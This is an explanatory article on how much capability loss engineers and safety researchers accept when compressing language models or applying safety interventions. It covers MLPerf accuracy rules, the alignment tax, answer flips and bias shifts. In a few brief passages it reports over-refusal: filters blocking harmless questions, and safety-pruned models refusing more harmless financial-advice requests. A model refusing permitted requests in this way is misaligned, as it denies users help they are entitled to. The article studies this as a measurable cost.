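# Tolerance thresholds for capability loss: from model compression to AI safety interventions

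## What a tolerance threshold for capability loss is

A tolerance threshold for capability loss is the largest drop in performance on harmless tasks that researchers or engineers will accept when they alter a model. Engineers who make neural networks smaller routinely use such limits, because most ways of shrinking a network reduce its accuracy somewhat. Safety researchers must also decide how much loss to accept when they alter a language model to give less help with, say, malware. Many use a similar rule, such as keeping 95 percent of the original score. Both groups measure the loss against the baseline model, which is the model before it was altered.

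### Pruning and quantization

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its input by one or more of these tables and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each.

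Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so a 4-bit version of a model rounds its weights much more coarsely than a 16-bit version and needs roughly a quarter of the memory. Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes whole neurons or layers. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) contrasts pruning, which removes parameters, with quantization, which keeps them all at lower precision. According to the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), zeros scattered individually through the weight tables need special hardware to bring a benefit, whereas removing whole structures can harm accuracy. One compromise is to zero two weights in every group of four.

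Both operations can take into account how they change the model's output. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares more than 35 compressed models, uses a method called SparseGPT for pruning. SparseGPT runs sample text through a layer, records the layer's input X, and looks for a sparser table W′ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its output W′X and the original table's output WX. The original layer's output is the only standard, so whatever the original model did with the sample text counts as correct, even if it did badly.

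### Safety interventions that cost capability

Some safety researchers also prune, but they choose the weights differently. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce a harmful response if each weight were set to zero. They then zeroed only weights that ranked high on this measure and were not among those that matter most for ordinary tasks. This removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Ning and colleagues, who pruned to reduce model size, usually removed half the weights in the tables they pruned.

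Unlearning also alters a trained model, to try to remove chosen knowledge, such as facts useful for building a weapon. Refusal training trains the model further on examples of declining harmful requests. A filter is a separate program that reads the user's requests or the model's answers and blocks some of them, without changing the model's weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that such external guards add delay and complexity. A filter can also make a system less useful, because it may block a harmless question that the model could have answered. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, whatever the mechanism.

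### Forms of the threshold

Capability loss is the fall in a model's score on harmless tasks after the alteration. The simplest limit is a maximum fall in percentage points. The main alternative is a limit on retention, which is the altered model's score divided by the baseline model's score. Ning and colleagues report their results as retention, where 1 means no loss and anything above 1 means a gain.

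A tolerance of "one percent" can mean an absolute drop or a relative one. OpenVINO's *nncf*, the documentation of a compression toolkit, gives a default maximum absolute drop of 0.01, which is one percentage point for accuracy measured from 0 to 1. Intel's *Tuning Strategies*, which documents another toolkit, Neural Compressor, shows the same 0.01 as a relative loss, equivalent to 99 percent retention. MLPerf, the industry's benchmark for the speed of AI hardware, also uses a relative threshold, expressed as retention.

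The examples below apply the common limits to a model that scores 65 percent on a test with four choices per question, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Limit | Lowest score accepted | Points lost | Share of the above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 64 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 99 percent retention | 64.35 | 0.65 | 1.6% |
| 95 percent retention | 61.75 | 3.25 | 8.1% |
| 90 percent retention | 58.5 | 6.5 | 16.25% |

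The last column matters because a model that knew nothing would still score 25 by guessing. Only 40 of the 65 points reflect ability, and the 3.25 points that a 95 percent rule lets a model lose come out of those 40. For a baseline score S, a guessing score g and a required retention r, the share of ability that the rule lets a model lose is (1 − r) × S ÷ (S − g).

The formula makes retention rules loosest where the baseline model is weakest. If the baseline model had scored 30 on the same test, a 90 percent rule would accept a score of 27, a loss of three of the five points above chance. With a baseline below about 27.8, an altered model that guessed at random would be expected to pass. On tests where the model must write the answer itself, such as the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, guesses are almost never right, so the correction hardly matters. The same 95 percent retention rule may therefore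 allow quite different losses of above-chance performance in two studies that use different tests.

Other limits apply to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better, so the threshold is a permitted rise, either in units or as a percentage of the baseline. Perplexity is easy to measure because it needs no test questions. But a given rise in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed change in score on a test that users would care about.

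The vaguest form accepts any loss "within noise", meaning no larger than the variation expected from drawing a different set of questions. For a model that answers 65 percent correctly, the standard error (the typical size of that variation) is about 1.5 points on a test of 1,000 questions and 4.8 points on a test of 100. A one-point fall on either test could easily be chance. But the rule perversely lets a researcher pass a larger loss by using fewer questions, because a smaller test is noisier. Clinical statisticians avoid this by setting a non-inferiority margin in advance and requiring the data to rule out any loss larger than that margin.

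### The alignment tax

Safety researchers call the loss caused by an intervention an *alignment tax*. Wiktionary's entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's concern was time, and his page *aligning adds time* proposes that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50 percent longer than a project cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. Christiano broadened the idea to include any gap in competence, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

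When researchers began to measure the tax on language models, they mostly reduced it to a difference in benchmark scores. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues compared models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On one set of evaluations, the prompt made small models significantly worse but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better, so the paper refers to both taxes and bonuses. Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and used the term "tax" for performance losses on standard tasks.

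Current definitions differ in small ways that affect any threshold built on them. Sun and colleagues subtract the score after safety training from the score of the pre-trained model, so their tax can be negative. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before answering, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance and sets it to zero if the model improves. The choice of baseline matters more. Orgad and colleagues mainly pruned models that had already been through safety training, so their losses exclude any capability lost in that earlier training.

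The size of the tax also depends on how well the intervention is carried out. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the safety training data to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent over ordinary fine-tuning on a set of direct refusals, while maintaining safety performance. Results like this support the advice in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) to measure safety and usefulness together and not to assume that a loss is unavoidable. Even when a loss falls within a threshold, a better method might have avoided it.

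Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into kinds in 2022. His post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes, which are losses relative to an unaligned baseline, from development taxes, the labour and computing that alignment consumes, and from time-to-deployment taxes, the delay before release. He also proposed restating the performance tax as money. If the aligned model needs T percent more computation at the time of use to get back to the old score, the tax is T percent. A model that must always answer twice, with the better answer kept, pays 100 percent. (For four tries on a tenth of all tasks Leike gives 40 percent, though counting only the extra tries, as he does for two, makes it 30.)

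Leike thinks that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If such research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to 11 percent, which a developer might well pay.

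These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and the 10 percent is extra cost, so it is not a rule of 90 percent retention. Leike's argument still gives a reason to have a threshold, namely that developers will not adopt a safety method that makes their product much worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same case and counts the difficulty of implementation as part of the tax. Because this reason concerns adoption, it limits how large the tax can be but leaves open whether the intervention works.

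### Keeping a model the same and making it different

That gap is less serious for compression. Ning and colleagues describe the general goal as preserving the original model's behaviour, and scores on ordinary tasks measure this directly, if crudely. The benefit is also easy to establish by counting the bytes saved.

A safety intervention has to change the model's behavior on some inputs and preserve it on the rest. Retention measures only how well behavior is preserved, so an intervention that did nothing would retain 100 percent of the baseline score and pass every threshold in the table above. The intended change has to be measured separately, and that measurement is less certain than a measurement of file size. Orgad and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals, and scored the responses with StrongREJECT, an automatic rating from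 0 to 1 of how far a response carries out a harmful request. Testing another jailbreak might have given a different score.

In compression, any changed answer is a departure from the goal, whereas a safety researcher wants some answers to change and may find that answers to related requests change too. For example, the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues refused more harmless requests for financial advice than the baseline models did. A trivia test would not detect that increase, however small the permitted drop in score.

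### Choosing settings and reporting results

Thresholds have two uses, which papers do not always distinguish. One is to choose settings. In OpenVINO's *Quantizing with Accuracy Control*, quantization ends when the drop on a validation set is smaller than the maximum allowed, and the software reports an error if it cannot meet that limit. Neural Compressor likewise tries one configuration after another until a model meets the criterion, and returns parts of the network to high precision if the first attempts fail. One of its strategies then quantizes the restored parts again, starting with the least sensitive, until the model no longer meets the criterion. This kind of search tends to use most of the allowed loss, so a limit of one point may in practice mean a loss of nearly one point.

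The other use of a threshold is to report success by checking a finished model against a limit. Orgad and colleagues use thresholds both ways in one appendix. To choose how many weights to prune, they looked for the setting with the highest TriviaQA accuracy among those that brought the harmfulness score below 0.1 on validation data. If none did, they took the setting with the lowest harmfulness score whose relative drop on TriviaQA was no more than 10 percent, so a baseline of 50 could fall to 45. The 10 percent limit is therefore only a fallback, and the first rule sets no explicit minimum for accuracy. Later, when they reused the same settings to prune other abilities, such as explaining why a request is harmful, they checked that general usefulness stayed at least 95 percent of the unpruned model's. They give no source for either figure, and the appendix doesn't link either one to a compression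 rule.

A score used to choose settings is weak evidence when it is also reported as a result. The search used TriviaQA as its proxy benchmark, the one test standing in for general usefulness. A search that favours settings with good TriviaQA scores will find some that do better on TriviaQA than on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the pruned models on sixteen further benchmarks, from mathematics to code. The largest drop was in instruction following, which TriviaQA does not test.

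## The one percent rule in pruning, quantization and MLPerf

### Early claims of no loss

Some of the first researchers to prune neural networks expected smaller networks to perform better. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla estimated how much deleting each weight w would raise the network's error on its training data. The estimate was ½hw², where h measures how sharply the error curves upward as the weight moves away from its trained value. They deleted the weights with the lowest estimates, retrained the network and repeated the process. In a network that read handwritten digits, they cut the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of four, and accuracy rose slightly. A network with fewer parameters has less capacity to memorize its training examples, so an improvement was plausible, and the researchers did not need to say how much loss they would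 accept.

By 2015 the main motive for pruning was to reduce the resources a network needs to run. Song Han and colleagues wanted to run image classifiers on phones, where fetching weights from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with them. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), they trained a network, removed the weights closest to zero and retrained the rest. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no reported loss of accuracy for either classifier. Without retraining, AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when about a third of the weights remained, compared with about a tenth with retraining.

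Each of these claims concerns one score on one dataset. For the two classifiers, that dataset was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Beyond a certain point, further compression reduces accuracy, and researchers have to choose how much loss to accept. They made different choices and reported them in ways that others could not compare. Davis Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) and counted 49 datasets and 132 network designs among them. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier one. Even papers that used nominally the same network often started from different baseline accuracies, so "no loss" in one could mean a lower final score than "a small loss" in another.

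Blalock and colleagues recommended reporting accuracy at five or more levels of compression so that readers could see the whole trade-off curve. A tolerance threshold reduces that curve to a single point, which makes methods easier to compare, but only if everyone uses the same baseline model, test and limit.

### The MLPerf rule

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark for running trained models, fixed all of these in advance. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes its first release, which drew more than 600 results from 14 organizations. For each task, the organizers supply a reference model with 32-bit weights. In the "closed" division, every company must use an equivalent of that model. Engineers may rewrite the software and quantize the weights, but the result must still score close to the reference model on the same test.

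| Task in the first release | Reference model | Reference score | Retention required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, large model | ResNet-50 | 76.46% correct | 99% |
| Image classification, small model | MobileNet | 71.68% correct | 98% |
| Object detection, large model | SSD-ResNet34 | 20 mAP | 99% |
| Object detection, small model | SSD-MobileNet | 22 mAP | 99% |
| English–German translation | GNMT | 23.9 BLEU | 99% |

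Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a model finds and labels the objects in a picture, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Under the 99 percent rule, ResNet-50's accuracy may fall from 76.46 to 75.70 percent, a loss of about three quarters of a percentage point.

The two small models, designed for phones, needed exceptions because they lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy in early experiments when quantized without retraining. The organizers retrained MobileNet so that its weights would tolerate rounding better, widened its margin to 2 percent and supplied ready-made 8-bit versions of both models. For the small object detector, they also lowered the required score to 22.0 mAP. Reddi and colleagues report that just converting that detector from one Google software format to another also cut its score from 23.1 to 22.3, a relative loss of 3.5 percent,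 because the second format handles overlapping boxes differently.

Reddi and colleagues chose the 99 percent figure mainly because quantized models could meet it with 8-bit numbers, the format that many companies expected to use. Their descriptions of the difficulty are hard to reconcile. They say the targets they adopted were achievable "with considerable effort", but a few paragraphs later they call a target of about 1 percent "easily achievable without retraining".

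They also say that end users' views informed the targets, and they recognize that the right limit depends on the application. They write that giving up 1 percent of accuracy to halve the cost of a system is sensible for identifying cat photos but less so for detecting pedestrians. Still, the table applies the same 99 percent to ResNet-50, which sorts photographs, and to the large object detector, whose image size the organizers chose partly on the advice of automotive customers. When the organizers assessed the first round against the benchmark's five aims, they left out the aim of matching targets to real uses because, they said, a fixed setting applies to every task.

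The closed division of the first release also banned pruning and retraining, because the organizers thought an unrestricted contest would favour companies with large machine-learning teams. Companies could prune in the separate "open" division, but there they could also change the quality target. The 1 percent margin in MLPerf was therefore a rule for quantization, and a researcher who cites it to support a pruning threshold is applying it to a method it didn't cover.

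### The stricter level of 99.9 percent

Later releases added a second level for some tasks. MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, describes the data-centre benchmarks as they stood in 2024 in an overview titled *MLPerf Inference*. The overview lists only a 99 percent level for image classification, object detection and speech recognition. Four kinds of task have both 99 and 99.9 percent levels: outlining structures in medical scans, answering questions about a passage, recommending products and summarizing news articles. The overview also gives 99 percent for MobileNet, which conflicts with the 2019 paper, and refers readers to the written rules as the authority.

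The extra level matters most when the baseline model is very accurate, because a small relative loss of accuracy can then mean a large relative rise in errors. The speech recognition model in the 2024 list gets 7.45 percent of words wrong. The rule applies to the share it gets right, so 99 percent retention allows an error rate of 8.38 percent, about an eighth more errors. Whisper, a more accurate speech model, gets only 2.07 percent wrong according to NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, which reproduces targets from the 2026 round. For Whisper, 99 percent retention allows an error rate of 3.05 percent, nearly 50 percent more errors, while 99.9 percent retention allows only about 5 percent more. Retention rules are therefore loosest for strong models when judged by additional errors, although they are loosest for weak models when judged by lost ability above chance.

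The 2024 list sets a different kind of limit for image generation, where two automatic scores for the generated pictures must each fall within a narrow range. The score for how well a picture matches its caption, for example, must be between 31.686 and 31.813. Even a system that scores too high fails, so the limit tests whether the altered model still behaves like the reference model.

### Why a speed test needs a quality floor

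Without a minimum score, a company could win a speed test by making its model less accurate. Reddi and colleagues note that a difference of a few percent in accuracy between image classifiers can mean five to ten times as much computation. If one chip ran an accurate classifier and another ran a less accurate one that needed less computation, their speeds would be a poor measure of the chips. With a minimum score, companies compete on speed alone.

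For this purpose, the exact level matters less than holding everyone to the same one. A floor of 98 or 99.5 percent would also have stopped companies from trading away accuracy without limit. The floor had to be low enough for ordinary quantization to meet and high enough to keep the models useful, and 99 percent met both conditions for most of the 2019 tasks. The organizers gave a similar reason for the MobileNet exception. They could not proceed with the low accuracy they first saw, because speed measurements would no longer have represented real use.

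The accuracy floor also has to apply to the system whose speed is measured. MLPerf uses a program called LoadGen to send requests to the computer under test. In one mode, the system processes the whole dataset and a script checks the accuracy of its answers. In the other, LoadGen times the system and by default discards the answers, because recording them would slow it down. A company could in principle run an accurate model in the first mode and a faster, less accurate one in the second. To detect this, the organizers require another test, which records a random sample of answers during a timed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run.

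Because the accuracy floor is fixed, later improvements in quantization can show up as higher speed. AIwire (2025) reported on a round in which companies increasingly used 4-bit numbers. The median speed on the language model Llama 2 70B had doubled in a year, and the best result had risen 3.3-fold, partly because of the smaller format. Those systems still had to meet MLPerf's accuracy limits, although the organizers had chosen the margin with 8-bit numbers in mind.

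Commercial services that host language models have no such obligation. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares hosted versions of six openly available models with copies that the benchmarking firm runs itself. Of 103 hosted versions, 24 scored statistically below the firm's copy of the same model. The firm lists possible causes, including quantized weights, limits on answer length and bugs. A customer who chooses a service by price and speed alone could get a worse version of the same model.

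### Current targets for language models

A language model's output is free text, so MLCommons first had to decide how to score it. For Llama 2 70B, it considered perplexity and the multiple-choice test MMLU, but rejected both because neither covers the whole generated answer. It chose three versions of ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a text shares with a reference answer. The questions come from OpenOrca, a dataset that includes a million answers written by GPT-4.

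All three ROUGE scores must stay above 99 percent of the 32-bit model's scores or, in the stricter category, above 99.9 percent. The 32-bit model scores 44.43 on the first measure, so the stricter limit allows a loss of about 0.04 points. Every entry in the first round met the stricter limit, and the 99 percent category stayed empty. The organizers also required answers to average within 10 percent of 294.45 tokens (words or pieces of words). Otherwise, a system could shorten or pad its answers and still score close to the 32-bit model on ROUGE, which measures shared words.

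| Model | MLPerf release | Accuracy required | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4.0 | 99% or 99.9% of the 32-bit model | Word overlap, plus answer length |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.0 | 99% of the 16-bit model | Word overlap and exact answers on long documents |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 99% of the 16-bit model | Word overlap in news summaries |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 99% of the 8-bit model | Exact answers and working code |
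| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.0 | A fixed score on each of three datasets | Exact answers and working code |

The percentage has barely changed since 2019, but the baseline models now have lower numerical precision. MLCommons measures both the largest Llama model and the small one against 16-bit versions, and DeepSeek-R1 against an 8-bit version. The 8-bit reference is reasonable because DeepSeek released the model in that form, so there was no more precise original to use. Still, "99 percent of the reference" no longer means 99 percent of a 32-bit model's score, and a paper that borrows the figure should also state the precision of its own baseline.

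For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) gives minimum scores directly: 82.92 percent on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, 74.95 percent on graduate-level science questions and 84.68 percent on programming problems. The system answers each question several times, which reduces the effect of luck. Eight attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems yield 240 answers, and 1 percent of the required score is about two correct answers.

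This was also the first MLPerf Inference benchmark to measure speed and accuracy on different data. The timed task is to summarize medical articles with little reasoning, while the accuracy questions call for long reasoning. That makes it easier for a system to do well on one and badly on the other, so the organizers added two checks. One runs the science questions in the timed mode, and the other requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10 percent of the reference.

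Secondary lists of these targets are not always reliable. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit baseline for DeepSeek-R1, but MLCommons lists an 8-bit one. For Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA lists a 32-bit baseline with both the 99 and 99.9 percent levels. Its reference scores for that model match the scores in MLCommons' 2024 list for GPT-J, which Llama 3.1 8B replaced, to four decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical scores, so NVIDIA probably carried over part of the old entry.

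### One percent as a habit

Researchers also use a 1 percent limit where no contest requires it. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, asked whether compressed image classifiers take less electricity to train. For each of nine networks, they defined the best pruning level as one that causes "no more than a 1% drop in accuracy". They removed the smallest weights, one percent of the network at a time, until accuracy fell by more than that. They applied the same limit to two other methods, one that overwrites the least significant bits of each weight with zeros and one that replaces large weight tables with products of smaller ones. They cite no source for the figure and do not mention MLPerf, so their paper is evidence that the limit is common, but not that researchers took it from MLPerf.

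In the final results, five of the nine pruned networks exceeded the one-point limit, with losses from 1.1 points for ResNet101 to 3.9 for VGG16 against the baselines in the paper's summary table. Mei and Stamp explain that they chose the pruning level on one set of images and measured the final accuracy on another. They also give three different baselines for VGG16: 65.5 percent in the table, and 69.3 and 62.5 percent elsewhere in the text. The pruned network scored 61.6 percent, so it lost 3.9, 7.7 or 0.9 points depending on the baseline, and only the last loss is within the limit. Blalock and colleagues had found similar inconsistencies between papers.

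The pruned networks generally took about as much electricity to train as the originals, or more, even though they had lost between 27 and 61 percent of their weights. Overwriting the low-order bits saved a large amount of electricity in almost every case. Mei and Stamp found this only because they metered the electricity. If they had reported just the share of weights removed and the accuracy retained, pruning would have looked like a success.

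### What "lossless" means for language models

Papers on compressing language models often call the result "lossless" or "near-lossless", but these terms have no agreed threshold. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025), Eldar Kurtic and colleagues quantize the Llama 3.1 models and call an 8-bit floating-point format lossless at every model size. With 8-bit integers they report losses of 1 to 3 percent, which they consider surprisingly low, though most of that range would fail a 99 percent rule. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Ruikang Liu and colleagues study models that reason at length. They describe quantization as lossless when it stores both the weights and intermediate results in 8 bits, or the weights alone in 4 bits, and they warn of significant risks to accuracy with fewer bits.

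Other evaluators accept any loss too small to distinguish from noise, as Artificial Analysis did when it identified 24 weaker services. Its combined score has an average margin of error of plus or minus 4.3 points, even after the firm raised the number of attempts at each long-document question from 10 to 25, so a service that had lost 1 percent of its accuracy would usually go undetected. The other 79 services may well match the original models, but the comparison can't establish that they are within 1 percent.

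One group may call a loss negligible when it is three times what MLPerf accepts, and another may be unable to measure a loss as small as MLPerf's limit. To compare two claims of near-lossless compression, readers need to know the size of the loss, the baseline and the size of the test.

### Why the rule suited compression

A 1 percent limit was a reasonable convention for the problem it was meant to solve, though nobody derived it from the harm a wrong answer causes. An engineer can measure the saving and weigh it against the lost accuracy, as in the cat-photo example. If the expected saving is missing, as in Mei and Stamp's pruned networks, an ordinary meter will show that it is.

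ResNet-50 also does only one thing, which is assign photographs to categories, so its accuracy on new photographs covers most of what a buyer wants from it. A single accuracy score covers less of what people want from a language model, which they use for many purposes, and the growing list of datasets and length checks in MLPerf reflects this. The company that accepts the loss in accuracy also usually gets the savings. It knows what it will use the model for, can test the compressed version on its own data, and can pay for a larger model if the result isn't good enough.

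Engineers who compress a model want to keep its behaviour, even though a compressed model with the same score as the original may get different questions right. MLCommons could use the output of the 32-bit version of Llama 2 as the standard for correctness because nobody was quantizing the model to change its answers.

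## Compressed models that keep their accuracy but behave differently

A compressed model can pass a 99 percent rule and still answer many questions differently from the baseline model. Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right, so new errors and new correct answers cancel out. An answer flip is a question that only one of the two models answers correctly.

### Answer flips

Suppose a baseline model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed version gets 30 of those 600 wrong but correctly answers 25 that the baseline missed.

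| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Baseline wrong | 25 | 375 | 400 |
| Total | 595 | 405 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 60 to 59.5 percent, so the compressed model retains 99.2 percent of the original's accuracy and passes the threshold. But 55 of the 1,000 answers (5.5 percent) flipped, 30 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The threshold limits the difference between these two numbers, whereas the total number of flips is their sum. In principle, the compressed model could correct all 400 of the original's mistakes and get 400 other questions wrong, which would flip 80 percent of the answers without changing accuracy.

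Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* for answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, after compression. They tested six ways of quantizing a language model on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the baseline, but five of the six methods flipped many answers, often 5 percent or more and in one case 13.6 percent. The exception was a method that stored only the weights in 8 bits and kept intermediate results at 16. These counts exclude questions that both versions got wrong in different ways. On multiple-choice tests, including them would raise the figures by another 20 to 40 percent.

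When a compressed model keeps its accuracy, about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is surprising because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to three others, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Rounding the weights shifts these probabilities slightly, so answers with small margins are the most likely to change, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0 percent of the right answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

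Those rates would change 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones in the table above. If a third of the 53 changed to the correct option, the model would gain 18 right answers and its score would fall by only 1.2 points. The actual share is usually higher than a third because the remaining options aren't equally likely, so gains and losses are even closer.

Whether flips matter depends on how people use the model. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when a customer's task closely resembles the benchmark, and they describe flips as only a warning. To check open-ended writing, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests with answers graded out of ten by GPT-4. The 16-bit Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, so all six would have failed a 99 percent rule on this test. When the researchers asked for the variables in a set of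 equations, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions they examined both listed pi, which is a constant. However, one quantized version of the 13-billion-parameter model beat its baseline by 0.35 points, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain the smallest of the losses.

Some answers flip even without compression. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many answers changed when they switched the software that ran a model, restarted it or grouped the requests differently. They attributed only the flips above that level to quantization.

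### Biased and unbiased answers

Flips can be more serious when the new answer relies on a stereotype. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten models in five ways each and tested the resulting 50 on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change, up to 21 percent of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse. The 21 percent figure comes from a dataset of conversations, where another language model judged the replies. On two multiple-choice datasets, which need no judge, 13 to 14 percent of responses flipped.

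Uncertainty seems to explain these flips too. Responses with high uncertainty flipped 10 to 20 percent of the time, while those with low uncertainty flipped less than 2 percent of the time on most datasets. The 4-bit models changed four to six times as many responses as the 8-bit ones. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others, differences that an average over all groups can hide.

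Hua and colleagues found no general increase in bias, since the overall scores that changed significantly were about equally likely to rise or fall. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports, for example, that all five quantization methods reduced biased responses in the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 but increased them in the 360-million-parameter version.

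Pruning can change bias much more. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used questions that give too little information to identify the person being asked about, so the right answer is always "unknown". Their stereotype score is the share of answers that choose the stereotyped person, and random guessing would give about 0.33. The table shows the results of removing half the weights with Wanda, which prunes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input.

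| Model | Rise in perplexity | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 0.282 | 0.519 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Perplexity was a misleading guide to changes in stereotype scores. Mistral would have passed a 5 percent limit on the rise in perplexity even though its stereotype score rose by 83.7 percent, while the two models whose stereotype scores hardly changed would have failed.

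Rath and Maliakkal's conclusion that pruning is a categorically greater risk than quantization rests on an uneven comparison. They set the 21 percent flip rate in the quantization study against their own results after removing 70 percent of the weights, when 47 to 59 percent of previously unbiased questions drew stereotyped answers. Perplexity in those models rose by 63 to 657 percent, so an engineer would probably have rejected them anyway. With half the weights removed, the share of such questions that drew stereotyped answers was 41 percent for Mistral, 8 percent for Phi and 1 percent for Gemma.

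### Knowledge and reasoning

A compressed model can also keep nearly all of its score on one kind of test and lose much more on another. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found this when it compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. One of its models, Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in 4 bits by a method called AWQ, retained 99.78 percent of the baseline score on knowledge tests (95 percent confidence interval 98.1 to 101.5) but 87.41 percent on reasoning tests (77.0 to 97.8).

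The reasoning figure averages three tests with very different results. The table also shows a test of instruction following and MMLU, one of the six tests used for the knowledge figure.

| Test | Baseline | 4-bit version | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.38 | 61.22 | 99.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.80 | 73.31 | 95.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 30.20 | 22.00 | 72.8% |
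| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 33.33 | 31.31 | 93.9% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 28.33 | 28.33 | 100% |

Most of the loss is in competition mathematics. The drop on GPQA-Diamond is only four answers out of 198. Retention on IFBench is exactly 100 percent, but with 300 questions the interval runs from 74.5 to 125.5 percent, so the identical score proves little. The intervals for knowledge and reasoning just fail to overlap, so reasoning probably did suffer more, though the true loss could be anywhere from 2 to 23 percent. The effect also depends on the model. The same method left Qwen-2.5-7B with 98.98 percent of its knowledge score and 95.39 percent of its reasoning score.

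Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers of compression methods have in effect optimized for knowledge tests, because they usually use those tests to validate their methods. An experiment that varied the sample text SparseGPT uses for pruning supports this. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.9 percent on GSM8K when pruned with ordinary web text and 55.0 percent when pruned with mathematics and science questions. Some of these questions came from the same collections as the tests, which may have raised the score. Changing the sample text did not significantly improve the quantized models.

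### Whether one benchmark can warn of other losses

If abilities failed in a fixed order, an engineer could monitor the one that fails first. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, looked for such an order in eight models. They damaged each model in four random ways, such as adding noise to the weights, and with three compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ). They then tested the models on 16 tasks in four answer formats.

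The measure c is a damaged model's score, corrected for guessing, divided by the undamaged model's corrected score. It roughly followed c = e^(−n × h), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. For any given damage, h is the same for every task, so a task with a larger n always loses more. Within a model, the order of tasks under compression correlated at 0.875 with the order under random damage, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

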